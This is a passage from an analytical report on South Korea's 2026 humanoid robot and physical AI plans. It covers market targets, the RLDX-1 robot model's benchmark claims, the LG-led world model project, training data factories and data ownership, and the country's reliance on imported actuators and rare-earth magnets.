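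The smaller companies include A-Robot, which makes humanoids, and Robotis, whose AI Worker has two arms on a wheeled base. Robotis demonstrated the AI Worker on 9 June 2026 at the start of a government physical AI project. The government expected the heads of both companies to attend its June briefing with the heads of much larger firms.

CJ Logistics, a logistics company, already uses a humanoid robot to pack goods for the cosmetics chain Olive Young at a distribution center in Yangji, south of Seoul. *10년 뒤 산업 판도 바꿀 기술은…나노로봇 등 26개 후보* (박, 2026) includes a company photograph of the robot. Packing is a reasonable first task for humanoids because the goods vary, the loads are light and mistakes usually have minor consequences.

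Reports of Korean trials tend to give the task and sometimes the number of robots, but not speeds or success rates. A factory manager would want to know how many pieces the robot finishes in an hour, how many of them it finishes without help, and how long it runs between breakdowns. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether a humanoid can pack boxes all day or needs help every few minutes.

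### Korea's 1 percent and China's output

At the June briefing, Kim Jung-kwan said Korea had 1 percent of the humanoid market and China had 40 percent. His target for Korea is 20 percent. In the remarks that 설 quotes, he gave no source for the market shares and did not say whether they measured robots sold or revenue. The two measures could differ widely, since a country that sells cheap robots has a smaller share of revenue than of robots sold.

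Hwang Jung-hoon, who heads a robotics center at the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, said in October that several Chinese companies, including AgiBot, had built more than 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. *황정훈 센터장 "휴머노이드 양산 시대, 韓 부품 생태계·파운데이션 모델 선점해야"* (설, 2026) does not make clear whether that figure is for each company or all of them together. As a rough illustration, if 5,000 robots were 40 percent of the market, Korea's 1 percent would be 125 robots.

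In January 2026 China created a customs category for "intelligent biomimetic robots", and it exported more than 10,000 of them in the first half of the year, according to 류 (2026), in *휴머노이드 쏟아지는데…수출입 통계도 못내*. At that rate, China exports as many in less than three weeks as Korea wants to place in a year. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese category includes four-legged robots and even mechanical fish and birds, while the export figure leaves out domestic sales. The Korean target isn't limited to humanoids either.

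Korea can't produce a similar figure for itself because its customs codes group humanoids with other industrial robots, or sometimes with miscellaneous machinery. MOTIR has asked the finance ministry for separate codes for humanoids and four-legged robots when the system changes in 2028. Until then, Korean trade statistics can't show whether the country is getting closer to 20 percent.

The share target also gets harder to meet as the market grows. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of worldwide humanoid sales in 2035 from 1.38 million to 6.48 million, according to *골드만삭스 "휴머노이드 시장 3배 더 커진다"…'실험'에서 '양산'으로* (김, 2026). A fifth of that is about 1.3 million robots, roughly 1,300 times the number the government wants to place in South Korea each year. Korean manufacturers would have to export nearly all of them, unless Korean companies bought far more than the government expects.

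Goldman Sachs nonetheless predicts that Korea will account for 30 percent of humanoid production in ten years, according to 남. Much of that would presumably have to come from Hyundai Motor Group, which plans to build more than 30,000 of its Atlas humanoids a year.

China can also draw on a large manufacturing industry. All ten Chinese car groups that sell at least a million vehicles a year have gone into robotics, according to 김 (2026), in *中 완성차 톱10 모두 휴머노이드 사업 진출…제조업 공급망 로봇으로 이동*. They can reuse their plants, suppliers and control technology, which are much the same advantages that the Korean plan relies on, and they have more robot makers to work with.

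### Selling at home first

A KIRIA official told 설 that Korean robots and parts would struggle to enter the world market directly, so the home market had to grow first. This makes sense for humanoids, which are still unfinished products. Early robots will break down, and an engineer can reach a factory in Ulsan in a few hours. The customer and the maker speak the same language, and the maker can fix the faults they find before foreign buyers see the next version. Public orders also give a small company evidence of demand to show a bank when seeking a loan.

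MOTIR prefers quick mass production to technical perfection. Producing at volume lowers the price of parts and pays for proper tooling. Some faults also appear only after months of real work, however long a company spends in the laboratory.

But the planned volumes are small for this purpose. Divided evenly, 1,000 robots a year would be 100 for each of the ten industries. Each of the 30 robot companies that Kim wants would make about 33 a year, which a workshop could build by hand. For the price of parts to fall much, a few makers would have to win most of the orders, or many different robots would have to use the same parts. The government's wish to support many companies makes the first less likely.

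Moving quickly is also risky for buyers. Hwang Jung-hoon considers reliability the hardest problem in robot hands, which are full of small motors and sensors and constantly knock against things. He also thinks American and Chinese humanoids are still far from meeting the car industry's safety and reliability standards. A factory that buys a robot with a weak hand gets data on how it fails, but also has to deal with the stoppages. If the first customers have a bad year, others may wait longer than they would have waited for a better robot. Sending the first 250 to laboratories reduces this risk but provides less information about factory work.

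### What six experts thought

*전문가 6인이 쓴 K-피지컬 AI 성적표…"정책 방향은 'A', 실행은 빠르게"* (진, 2026) asked six experts in August 2026 to grade the government's physical AI policy. Choi Hong-seop of the AI company Maum AI and Hwang Gun-pil of Aniai, which makes cooking robots, gave it an A. Zhang Byoung-tak, a computer scientist at Seoul National University, gave it an A-minus, and Cho Nam-min of Angel Robotics gave it a B. Eom Yoon-seol of A-Robot and Kim Yong-seok, a chip specialist at Gachon University, approved of the direction but didn't give a grade.

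All six have some stake in the policy. Five of them run companies, Zhang also chairs the K-Humanoid Alliance, and Kim chairs the M.AX group for AI chips. Their good grades are therefore not very surprising, and their criticisms are more useful. Choi added that his grade was for direction and determination more than results.

The most common argument was that the government should buy robots as well as pay for research. Choi argued that research grants lead to papers and prototypes but not to production lines, parts suppliers or repair teams. Without sales, output stays low, prices stay high and the robots collect no data. He wanted public hospitals, railways, power stations and the fire service to give priority to Korean robots that meet set standards. These buyers would tolerate early failures but drop products that did not improve.

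Three weeks later, the government approved the purchase of 1,080 Korean humanoids. This only partly answers the criticism, because the first of them go to researchers, and Choi's proposal depends on performance and safety standards that are not yet ready. Without a rule for dropping bad products, public purchasing could keep weak companies in business for years.

Zhang wanted bolder spending and more effort from Samsung and Hyundai, since start-ups may not be able to manufacture robots on their own. Eom warned against putting all the research money into AI, because even a very good model is no use in a robot that can't move properly. Her company, A-Robot, builds robot bodies and would benefit if some of the money went to hardware, but the reliability problems that Hwang Jung-hoon describes support her argument.

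Hwang Gun-pil and Cho questioned the emphasis on humanoids. Hwang said the aim should be to solve problems in real workplaces, and that each industry may need a different kind of machine. Cho suggested widening the K-Humanoid Alliance into a physical AI alliance that includes wearable robots that support the body. Neither man's company depends on humanoids. Hwang's Aniai makes cooking robots, and Cho's Angel Robotics makes wearable ones. They may still be right, because when a job stays the same all day, a fixed arm can't fall over and is likely to be cheaper and faster than a humanoid.

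A humanoid has a better chance in a place like a shipyard, where one worker may do many small jobs and climb ladders between them. Even there, it has to do each job well enough to be worth buying.

Eom argues that Korea meets three conditions for humanoid demand: a shrinking workforce, high wages and a strong manufacturing base. In her view, the United States has only the high wages, and China still has many workers at moderate wages. Her argument explains well why Korean factories want automation, but a worker shortage also makes ordinary robot arms more valuable. And if Chinese demand is as weak as she thinks, that hasn't stopped China from becoming the largest producer of humanoids.

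The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, surveyed 100 manufacturers with at least 500 workers and found that 84 percent were using physical AI or planning to, according to *제조기업 84% 피지컬AI 도입한다…“다음은 휴머노이드”* (류, 2026). The manufacturers expected the largest gains in assembly and had high hopes for humanoids. But the 84 percent includes companies that only plan to use physical AI, which covers much more than humanoids.

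The government's yearly target is for specialized robots, so factories can choose arms and wheels instead of humanoids. Trials of the 20 humanoids now cleared could provide better evidence than any survey, especially if the companies also tested a two-armed robot on wheels washing the same chip parts and published both sets of results.

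## Korean robot AI models and their training data

The best-known Korean robot foundation model, RLDX-1, beat Nvidia's models on all eight simulated benchmarks that its developers reported, but they did not test it against several of the strongest foreign systems. The government is paying LG Electronics and nine partners 34 billion won to develop a world model, and the science ministry, MSIT, wants a leading general-purpose model by mid-2029. Data is the weaker part of the effort. RLDX-1 learned mostly from public recordings of foreign robots, and the ten data factories meant to supply Korean recordings were still only planned at the end of June 2026.

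### From camera images to movements

Many current robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle on the top shelf", and produces movements. One example is RLDX-1, developed by the Korean start-up RLWRLD and the university KAIST. Their *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two main parts.

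One part is a vision-language model, trained on images and text to interpret scenes. RLWRLD started from Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on questions about robots, such as where the hand is relative to an object and which step comes next. The model receives four video frames with the instruction and condenses the information needed for the movement into 64 lists of numbers.

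The other part, the action model, combines those numbers with the robot's current joint positions. It produces a short sequence of commands at once, 40 steps long for the humanoid in the tests. The method is called flow matching. In training, the developers take a recorded movement *a* and random noise *ε* and mix them:

*a*(τ) = τ*a* + (1 − τ)*ε*

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The model learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recording. When the robot is operating, there is no recording, so the model starts from noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts to reach a usable movement.

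Flow matching helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half of the human operators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would steer into the obstacle, while one trained with flow matching can steer to one side.

RLDX-1 also has three modules for jobs where a single image isn't enough. A motion module compares video frames to judge how things are moving. A memory module keeps summaries of earlier moments. A third module takes in joint torque and, on some robots, touch, and learns to predict the next sensor readings. A robot needs this kind of torque or touch data to push a plug into a socket it can't see.

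Speed matters too, because the scene changes while the model is computing. The developers cut the time for one cycle from 71.2 to 43.7 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor. A box on a conveyor moving at half a meter per second would travel 2.2 centimeters during the faster cycle, down from 3.6.

### World models and the shortage of robot data

A VLA predicts a movement from a scene, while a world model predicts the next scene from the current one, often given a movement. Physics simulators also predict the next scene, but they use equations programmers wrote, whereas a world model learns from video how things usually behave. That makes it more flexible with objects such as cloth and cables, but it can also produce impossible scenes, such as a hand passing through a table.

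The main attraction is training data. Nvidia, which sells world models and simulation tools, says that collecting and labeling data for every new task and environment is a major challenge in robotics. Unlike online text, robot data usually has to be recorded deliberately, by someone who sets up a robot with sensors and moves it.

Robot training data is scarce. Fourier ActionNet, one of RLDX-1's sources, has 30,000 recordings of humanoids that total about 140 hours, an average of about 17 seconds each. If all of the roughly 1.5 million episodes in RLDX-1's first training stage were that long, they would total about 7,000 hours, less than a year of continuous movement. The recordings also come from different bodies, and the joint angles of a five-fingered hand can't simply be copied to a two-fingered gripper.

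About 150,000 of those episodes are synthetic. To make each one, Kim and colleagues began with the first frame of a real recording. An AI model wrote a new instruction, and an image editor could change the table, the object or the lighting. A video model then generated a clip of the robot doing the task. The clip contained no joint data, so another model estimated which movements would have produced it. The team replayed those movements in a simulator and discarded clips that didn't match.

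In a controlled test with one type of humanoid, adding the synthetic data raised the average success rate on 24 simulated tasks from 41.0 to 50.1 percent. The rate was 45.6 percent with a quarter of the synthetic data and 46.6 percent with half. Generated video contains no force or touch data, so it can't replace real recordings for jobs that depend on touch, such as fitting a connector.

### The government's three-year aim

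MSIT announced its strategy for Korean models on 23 March 2026, three months before the June briefing. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented it at KAIROS, a KAIST test site built entirely with Korean technology. According to *정부, 3대 기반기술 개발·메가 프로젝트로 'K-피지컬 AI' 확보* (박, 2026), the strategy consisted of three shared base technologies and three "mega projects" tied to industries such as cars and shipbuilding. Those projects were all for physical AI and are different from the three mega-projects of June. MSIT's July strategy has the same title as the March one, so the June plan included a program that the ministry had already started.

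Herald Business reports that the general-purpose model Bae promised in June is to be based on a world model, and that MSIT would then develop models for particular sectors from it. The July strategy added plans for a government-wide library of data from different fields and ministries, and for more data collection in manufacturing, transport and agriculture, according to 박.

The order makes sense because a world model can generate training data for the general model, which in turn gives each industry a starting point. A delay in the first step would therefore affect all the later ones. MSIT awarded the first step to the LG consortium through a tender.

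### The LG-led world model project

The project began on 9 June 2026 with a meeting at LG Science Park in Seoul. Its ten members are LG Electronics, KT, Maum AI, Holiday Robotics, Robotis, Crowdworks, Alchera, KAIST, Seoul National University and the Telecommunications Technology Association. Han, in *We Will Create the GPT of Robots*, describes the main roles:

- LG Electronics leads the project and is building the world model on EXAONE, LG's own large AI model.
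- KT is using its generative AI model, Mi:dm, to help connect the world model to a model that controls robots.
- Holiday Robotics is developing a Korean physics simulator.
- Robotis is in charge of robot hardware and control.
- KAIST and Seoul National University are trying several kinds of world model. One reconstructs scenes in 3D and another generates video. A third, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel.

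RLWRLD is not a member of the LG project, although KAIST works on both that project and RLDX-1. The government's main world model project and the best-known Korean VLA are therefore separate, at least formally.

The budget is 34 billion won over two years, as Han and Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Project to Localize Core Physical AI Technologies* report. Another English article by the newspaper has 34 billion in the text but 340 billion in a subheading, probably because of a translation error. Korean counts large sums in units of 100 million, so 34 billion won is written as "340" of those units, and the article carries a note that AI helped to translate it.

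The 34 billion won (about $22 million at the late-June exchange rate) comes to 17 billion won a year, less than a third of the 55 billion won that the 2027 budget proposal gives MSIT for a general-purpose physical AI model. Kim Young-joon, who heads LG Electronics' AI research lab and directs the project, calls it a "bridge project" that should quickly produce a basic working version and test it repeatedly in the field.

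The consortium aims for a robot trained with the world model to succeed at least 20 percentage points more often than the same robot without it, a gain that Asia Business Daily describes as better than the best current result in the world. The members will train the world model, connect it to a robot foundation model, test the robot, study its failures and train again. They plan four such rounds in two years, ending with demonstrations in real workplaces. The work will end in December 2027 if the two years are the 2026 and 2027 budget years, or in June 2028 if they run from the opening meeting.

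A 20-point gain is an ambitious target compared with the nine points RLWRLD gained from synthetic data, though the tests will be different. Its difficulty and value depend heavily on the starting point. A robot that improves from 40 to 60 percent would meet the target but still be useless on most production lines. Improving from 75 to 95 percent would be much harder and more valuable, so the consortium should publish both the starting and final figures.

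The other main product is what Kim calls a "recipe" for building a Korean world model. He plans to release the results on the code-sharing site GitHub, with tools for small companies that have little data of their own. He also wants the whole system to be Korean, including the simulator. Korean developers have relied mostly on foreign simulation platforms, and a company that depends on one has little control over its price or future. The risk is that a Korean replacement could take years to become as good, while robot makers elsewhere keep using the better tool.

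Kim also asked for a national facility that combines fast storage, graphics processors and a place to test models, because physical AI has to process far more video than a language model does. The planned data centers could eventually provide some of this, but not in time for the project.

### How RLWRLD trained RLDX-1

RLWRLD released RLDX-1 in May 2026. Its chief executive, Junghee Ryu, told the launch audience that robot AI had been "stuck on 'seeing' and 'talking'" and that robots in factories needed to grasp and feel, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Nvidia executives attended the launch. The company also has a link to the government through Jinwoo Shin, a KAIST professor and the last author on the technical report, who chairs the technology and infrastructure subcommittee of Korea's national AI strategy committee. He was with Bae at KAIROS in March.

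The developers trained the model in three stages. In the first, it learned general skills from about 1.5 million episodes, which took about 195 hours on 64 Nvidia H200 processors. In the second, which took another 15 hours, they added memory, motion and force sensing and specialized the model for particular robots, including ALLEX, an upper-body humanoid with 48 degrees of freedom. The third stage trains the model for a single task.

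For that last stage, the developers sometimes used reinforcement learning, in which the robot practices and learns from what worked. In one task, ALLEX had to twist a light bulb in a socket until it lit. The robot needed 12.7 twists on average after copying human demonstrations. Three rounds of practice reduced the average to 4.1, and the robot finished faster than the people who had controlled it remotely. A factory could use this method to improve a robot's performance if it had a place where the robot could fail safely.

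The first stage of RLDX-1's training used 12,480 processor-hours, which is very little by the standards of large language models. The model was limited more by a shortage of recordings than by computing power, so gigawatts of new data centers would not have solved its main problem.

Very little of the early training data was Korean:

| Data in the first training stage | Type of robot | Episodes |
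|---|---|---|
| Open-X-Embodiment | Single arms | 870,000 |
| DROID | Single arms | 92,000 |
| Galaxea Open-World | Two-armed robots | 114,000 |
| AgiBot World | Humanoids | 275,000 |
| Fourier ActionNet | Humanoids | 30,000 |
| Humanoid Everyday | Humanoids | 9,000 |
| RLWRLD's synthetic data | Humanoids | 150,000 |

In the first stage, all of the real recordings of two-armed robots and humanoids came from Chinese machines made by Galaxea, AgiBot, Fourier and Unitree. The synthetic data also showed a Fourier humanoid. The second stage added Korean recordings, in which RLWRLD's operators remotely controlled ALLEX and a German-made arm.

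The software is international as well. Besides the Alibaba model, RLWRLD used Nvidia's video tools for synthetic data, and its code builds on the framework of Nvidia's robot model, according to the project's code page, *RLDX-1*. The Korean team did most of its own work on the action model, the memory and the force sensing. This was a sensible way for a two-year-old company to compete, and insisting on Korean parts throughout would have made the model much worse. But RLDX-1 would fall well short of the complete localization that Kim Young-joon wants.

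### Was RLDX-1 first in the world?

Ryu spoke at the June briefing in front of President Lee. He said that his company's open-source model had beaten Nvidia in every evaluation on several benchmarks and ranked first in the world, 설 reports. The main evidence is a set of simulated tests. For each one, the developers trained the models further on that test's own training data and measured how often they succeeded. The table shows the results in percent for RLDX-1, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence:

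| Simulated test | RLDX-1 | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: standard tasks for one arm | 97.8 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus: similar tasks with disturbances | 86.7 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
| SIMPLER: Google robot, matched scenes | 81.5 | 76.1 | 72.7 |
| SIMPLER: Google robot, varied scenes | 77.4 | 57.1 | 68.4 |
| SIMPLER: WidowX arm | 71.9 | 57.1 | 46.9 |
| RoboCasa Kitchen: kitchen tasks | 70.6 | 66.2 | 62.1 |
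| GR-1 Tabletop: humanoid tasks | 58.7 | 47.6 | 15.4 |
| RoboCasa365: single and multi-step tasks | 32.1 | 26.9 | 16.9 |

The test results support the first half of Ryu's claim. RLDX-1 beat both Nvidia models in the comparison, N1.5 and N1.6, on all eight tests. Its lead over π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus was too small to mean much. On multi-step RoboCasa365 tasks it had not seen in training, RLDX-1 succeeded 5.6 percent of the time, which was the highest rate among the six models but still very low.

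The results show at most that RLDX-1 was the best of six models in a comparison its own developers ran in spring 2026, which is much less than "first in the world." Kim and colleagues compared it with five models from two foreign developers. They did not test Google's Gemini Robotics or Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, which they cite. They also left out Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, although RLWRLD used its framework.

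The headline result from the tests on real robots is 86.8 percent for RLDX-1 on ALLEX, against about 40 percent for each of its rivals. The developers call this a success rate, but it averages two success rates and two progress scores, which give partial credit. In the pouring task, for example, a robot that picks up the pot and cup, pours and then gets stuck scores 50 percent.

The ALLEX tasks also suit RLDX-1's additions. In one, a person puts an object into one of three boxes, and the robot later has to choose that box. RLDX-1 succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, while the other two models, which had no memory of what the person did, scored 29.2 and 33.3 percent, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the memory module works, but much weaker evidence about which model is better at ordinary tasks, where the lead was often smaller. When a different humanoid had to move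 new kinds of objects to a new place, RLDX-1 succeeded 54.2 percent of the time and π0.5 45.8 percent.

Plug insertion is the test closest to electronics assembly. RLDX-1 succeeded in eight of 24 attempts (33.3 percent), compared with five of 24 for π0.5 (20.8 percent) and four of 24 for GR00T N1.6 (16.7 percent). Force sensing probably helped, but three more successes than π0.5 are weak evidence that RLDX-1 is better at the task. Its failure rate of two in three is also too high for any factory.

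Ryu's description of the model as open source also needs qualifying. RLWRLD's code is open for anyone to use, but the license for the trained model forbids commercial deployment, so a manufacturer would need a separate agreement to use it on a production line. RLWRLD's page for one version, *RLDX-1-PT-IMG*, also warns that the model may not work on an unfamiliar robot without more training. Researchers can use the model freely. *Harness VLA* (2026), for example, used RLDX-1 as a ready-made component for kitchen tasks, under the control of a separate AI agent.

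Even with these reservations, RLDX-1 is a strong result for a small company. It shows that a Korean model can match well-known American ones on shared tests when trained on the same data, but Korea still lacks exclusive training data.

### Google's factory trial

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA on 10 November. The company had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets and placed them in assigned containers, succeeding in 96 percent of attempts, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A separate model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

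凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that this was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long each took or the speed of the line. A 96 percent success rate means one failure in 25, so on a line that needs a bracket every minute, somebody would have to step in two or three times an hour. That would still be too often for many factories, though it is close enough that better recovery from mistakes might solve the problem.

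RLDX-1 and Google's model did different tasks on different robots, so these numbers don't show whether RLDX-1 is behind or by how much. More importantly, Google's model has worked on a customer's production line, while the RLDX-1 results come from simulations and staged tests. A similar trial in a Korean car plant would be more informative than another benchmark.

Google's model also improved quickly. Its success rate rose from 0 with the earlier model to 93 percent at closing a toolbox, and from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup. It succeeded at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan only 52 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). MSIT's model is due in mid-2029, when it will have to beat systems several generations newer than these.

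A Korean robot maker could save years of work by using a foreign model instead of a Korean one. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available to Google's robotics partners, and its predecessor could adapt to a new robot body within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. But the maker would depend on a supplier that also works with its competitors, and its customers might not want Google to use recordings from their factories to improve its next model. For a shipyard, a Korean model that was somewhat worse in general might be the better product if it could be trained there without any data leaving the yard.

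Google has the same data problem. It trained Gemini Robotics 2 with remotely operated robots, video examples and simulation, but models still can't do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. This is the best argument for the data factories. If every new task needs its own recordings, a country with many kinds of factories could build a collection that Google would find hard to match.

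### What a data factory would do

The ten planned Korean data factories, one per industry, might achieve something similar to China's AgiBot World collection, which contains more than a million recordings of 217 tasks, made with over 100 robots of the same model. Each factory would need about ten robots for the ten together to match that fleet.

The work starts with recording, which is done in two main ways. In remote operation, a person moves and a robot copies the movement. RLWRLD's operators wear a virtual reality headset, wrist trackers and gloves that track their fingertips, while the system records ALLEX's cameras, joint positions and torque together. The resulting data fits the robot exactly, but recording it is slow, and the operator can't feel what the robot touches as well as they could with bare hands.

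The alternative is to record skilled workers, if they agree, at their normal jobs with cameras and sensor gloves. This is faster and captures how an expert does the work. But human hands differ from robot hands in proportions and strength, so engineers must convert the movements. Cameras also can't measure how hard the worker is pressing.

Operators also need to plan what to vary. Kim and colleagues kept the grip and the order of steps the same but changed where objects were and how long the robot waited. They then trained the model, watched where it failed and recorded more examples of those situations. A good data factory would therefore need working robots and a team that trains models, as well as a recording studio.

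Somebody then has to label the data with the task, when each step started and ended, and whether the task succeeded. AI can do a first pass, but an experienced welder may be the only person who can tell a sound weld from a bad one. Correctly labeled failed attempts are worth keeping because a robot has to learn how to recover.

Simulation can then multiply the recordings, as RLWRLD did. The factory should test the new data by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the two on a real robot. Counting hours of recordings would be much easier, but it would reward a site for filming the same simple movement thousands of times.

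Finally, the data has to reach other companies in a form they can use. RLDX-1 accepts recordings in the LeRobot format, with a file that identifies each group of joints. If the ten factories choose different formats, or leave out torque because their first robots don't measure it, combining their data later will be expensive.

The data factories were at an early stage when the government announced them. At the end of June, Lee Yun-haeng, whose company Aidin Robotics makes robot hands, described them as still to come and expected them to increase demand for robots, 설 reports. The whole robot program still needed the finance ministry's approval at that time. It is unclear whether any of the ten factories had opened by early December, or who will run them. The most similar project with a known budget is MSIT's 40 billion won training center.

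### Who owns the recordings, and who will share them

It is also unclear who owns the data, which may be harder to settle than the technology. When a robot is recorded fitting a dashboard in a car plant, the carmaker has designed the process, a worker has supplied the skill, a robot company has provided the machine, and the state may have paid for the session. Each could argue for some control over the recording. MSIT's plan for a government-wide library suggests that it expects to share at least the publicly funded data, but a right to train on that data would not settle who owns it.

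Manufacturers have good reasons not to share video of their production lines. It can show a line's layout, its speed, how often parts fail and sometimes an unreleased product. Removing faces and logos doesn't hide any of this. A parts supplier may also have promised its customer to keep the process secret, in which case it can't decide alone whether to share the data.

The plan also has an internal conflict. Kim Young-joon told Han that factory data and experience of running equipment are Korea's advantage because outsiders can't easily get them. A company would want to keep them from its rivals for the same reason. The leading shipbuilder gains little from a shared welding model if the second-largest gains more. If the consortium publishes a model trained on Korean factory data, Chinese companies can download it too.

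The argument for sharing data is that RLDX-1 would probably not exist if every company had kept its recordings secret. AgiBot published its recordings, and a Korean competitor used them to build a better model. AgiBot presumably valued having researchers work with its robots more than secrecy. Korean companies could make the same judgment about common skills, such as picking up boxes or opening doors, which reveal little about how a particular product is made.

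For more sensitive work, the recordings could stay in the factory. The manufacturer would train a general model further on site and share only the improved model, or nothing. This is close to what Kim has in mind for small companies, but "a little data" may still be a lot for them. For GR-1 Tabletop, Nvidia's simulated humanoid benchmark, RLWRLD trained RLDX-1 on 1,000 demonstrations of each task. Recording that many on a real robot would take 33 hours per task, assuming two minutes for each demonstration, including resetting the scene. A trained model can also reveal something about its training data, so keeping the recordings in the factory reduces the risk of exposing sensitive information but doesn't eliminate it.

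The government could require companies that receive its grants to share their recordings. That would probably work with small manufacturers, which need the money to try a robot at all. Samsung's and Hyundai's factories could provide some of the most useful recordings, but the government has less influence over these companies because they can pay for their own robots and have robot businesses to protect.

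## Actuators, hands, sensors and chips

In 2023 Korean makers of industrial robots bought about four fifths of their drive parts abroad, nearly all from Japan. Korea also gets most of its permanent magnets, which robot motors need, from China. The June plan includes a research program for three parts in which Korea is weak. LG Electronics and Hyundai Mobis are moving into mass production of actuators. Korean processors for robots are further off, with prototypes due in 2028.

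### How a robot joint works

An actuator consists of a motor, a reduction gear, sensors and a small controller, as 류 (2026), in *LG전자, '악시움' 앞세워 로봇 핵심부품 생태계 주도한다*, explains. A motor small enough to fit in a joint spins fast but has little turning force, or torque. The reduction gear trades speed for torque. For a gear with ratio *N* and efficiency *η*:

joint torque = *η* × *N* × motor torque

joint speed = motor speed / *N*

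A motor might produce 1 newton-meter of torque at 3,000 turns a minute. With a 100-to-1 gear that is 80 percent efficient, the joint gets 80 newton-meters at 30 turns a minute. Holding a 5-kilogram box 60 centimeters from the shoulder takes about 29 newton-meters, and the arm must also support its own weight.

The gear also has to be precise. If the shoulder has 0.1 degrees of play, the hand can be off by a millimeter, which may be enough to miss a socket. Many robots use strain wave gears, which have almost no play because a thin steel ring flexes to keep many teeth engaged at once. The ring has to flex millions of times without cracking, so these gears are hard to make well. They also take much of the shock when a robot falls.

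A robot hand fits many small joints, and often touch sensors, into a space the size of a human hand. A force-torque sensor, usually in the wrist or fingertips, measures how hard the robot is pushing along three axes and twisting around them. In a common design, a piece of metal bends slightly under load and gauges on its surface measure the strain. A robot can use these measurements to tell whether a plug is sliding into place or jammed.

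These parts greatly affect a humanoid's cost and reliability because each robot has so many of them. ALLEX, the upper-body robot in the RLDX-1 tests, has 48 degrees of freedom, and each usually needs its own motor. Saving 100,000 won on each of 48 motors would cut the robot's cost by 4.8 million won. If each of 48 actuators had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, 38 percent of the robots would have at least one failure that year.

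### The three weak parts

Accounts of the plan's research program disagree on one of the three robot parts it covers. 류 and Samil PwC list actuators, hands and sensors, while 설 lists hands, sensors and reduction gears. The first list is probably right, because two accounts give it and the government's 2027 budget proposal also includes money for actuators. A reduction gear is part of an actuator, so the difference is smaller than it looks. It would matter most to a company that makes only gears, which might need a partner to apply for an actuator project.

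The budget proposal has a slightly different list: sensors, actuators and batteries for humanoids. The government added these in July to a program for products that could lead world markets, according to Financial News' *Budget for Key Future-Industry Components to Rise* (2026). The 62 billion won proposed for 2027 would fund development and let companies test the parts in real working conditions. Hands are not on the list, despite the reliability problems Hwang Jung-hoon describes, so money for them would have to come from elsewhere in the humanoid budget.

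Some suppliers worry more about getting parts into production after the research is done. Kang Deok-hyun, head of the parts maker RS Automation, told a National Assembly forum in October that the government should judge its parts policy by mass production and exports, Edaily reports. His company would benefit from such a change, but he has a point, because a gear that performs well in a laboratory is of little use to a robot maker that needs 5,000 identical ones at a fixed price.

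### Japanese gears and Chinese magnets

In 2023, Korean robot makers got 80.3 percent of their drive parts, including motors and reduction gears, from foreign suppliers, up from 77.7 percent in 2021. Japan supplied 97.8 percent of those imports, or about 79 percent of all the drive parts used. These industry ministry figures, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's Future Industries Still Rely on Foreign Key Components*, are the most detailed on imports, but they cover manufacturing robots and so are only a rough guide to humanoids.

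For other parts, Korean robot makers have been switching from Japanese to Chinese suppliers. Between 2021 and 2023, Japan's share of sensors fell from 74.3 to 43.1 percent, while China's rose from 23.2 to 48.4 percent. Japan was the largest source of control parts in 2021, with 57.3 percent, but by 2023 China had 95.8 percent. Korean makers can evidently change suppliers quickly when a cheaper part is good enough. They have not done so with drive parts, which suggests that precise gears and motors are harder to replace.

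A Korea International Trade Association report from January 2026 put the Korean share of robot parts and materials in the 40 percent range, according to Financial News' *Localization Rate of Korean Robot Parts Stuck in the 40% Range* (2026). This is close to the 45 percent baseline for the August program's target of 80 percent. The Korean share of drive parts was much lower, at about 20 percent in 2023.

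Price is one obstacle to replacing the imports. An Asia Business Daily headline, *Korean Parts Cost 100,000 Won, Chinese Just 3,000*, implies a 33-fold difference. This is probably an extreme case, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a robot maker that needs dozens of the same part.

Low volume keeps Korean parts expensive. 류 reports that robot makers specify their own dimensions and control methods, so suppliers often have to develop a separate product for each customer and make it in small numbers. Robot makers also order too few parts to get a discount.

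Heo Jeongwoo, the chief technology officer of Rainbow Robotics, told The Asia Business Daily that Korea has no companies making the materials and equipment needed to produce gears, motors and sensors, and no investment in them. If he is right, research grants for the parts themselves will not be enough, because a new Korean gear factory would still have to import its machines and perhaps its steel.

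Korea's dependence on Chinese magnets is the hardest to remove. Joint motors use rare-earth magnets because weaker ones would make the motors bigger and heavier. In 2025 Korea relied on China for 88.8 percent of its permanent magnets, according to The Asia Business Daily. Korean magnet makers also depend on China, because they import Chinese rare earths that are first processed in Japan. In January 2026 China began restricting exports of certain materials to Japan, and people in the industry believed the restrictions covered seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The Asia Business Daily reports that Korean magnet makers expected to be among the first affected.

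The 80 percent target is also easy to misread, because a motor from a Korean factory might count as Korean even if its magnets are Chinese. The government could reach its target and a single Chinese export rule could still stop production.

### The suppliers

Start-ups and small companies used to dominate Korean robot parts, but several large manufacturers have now entered the business:

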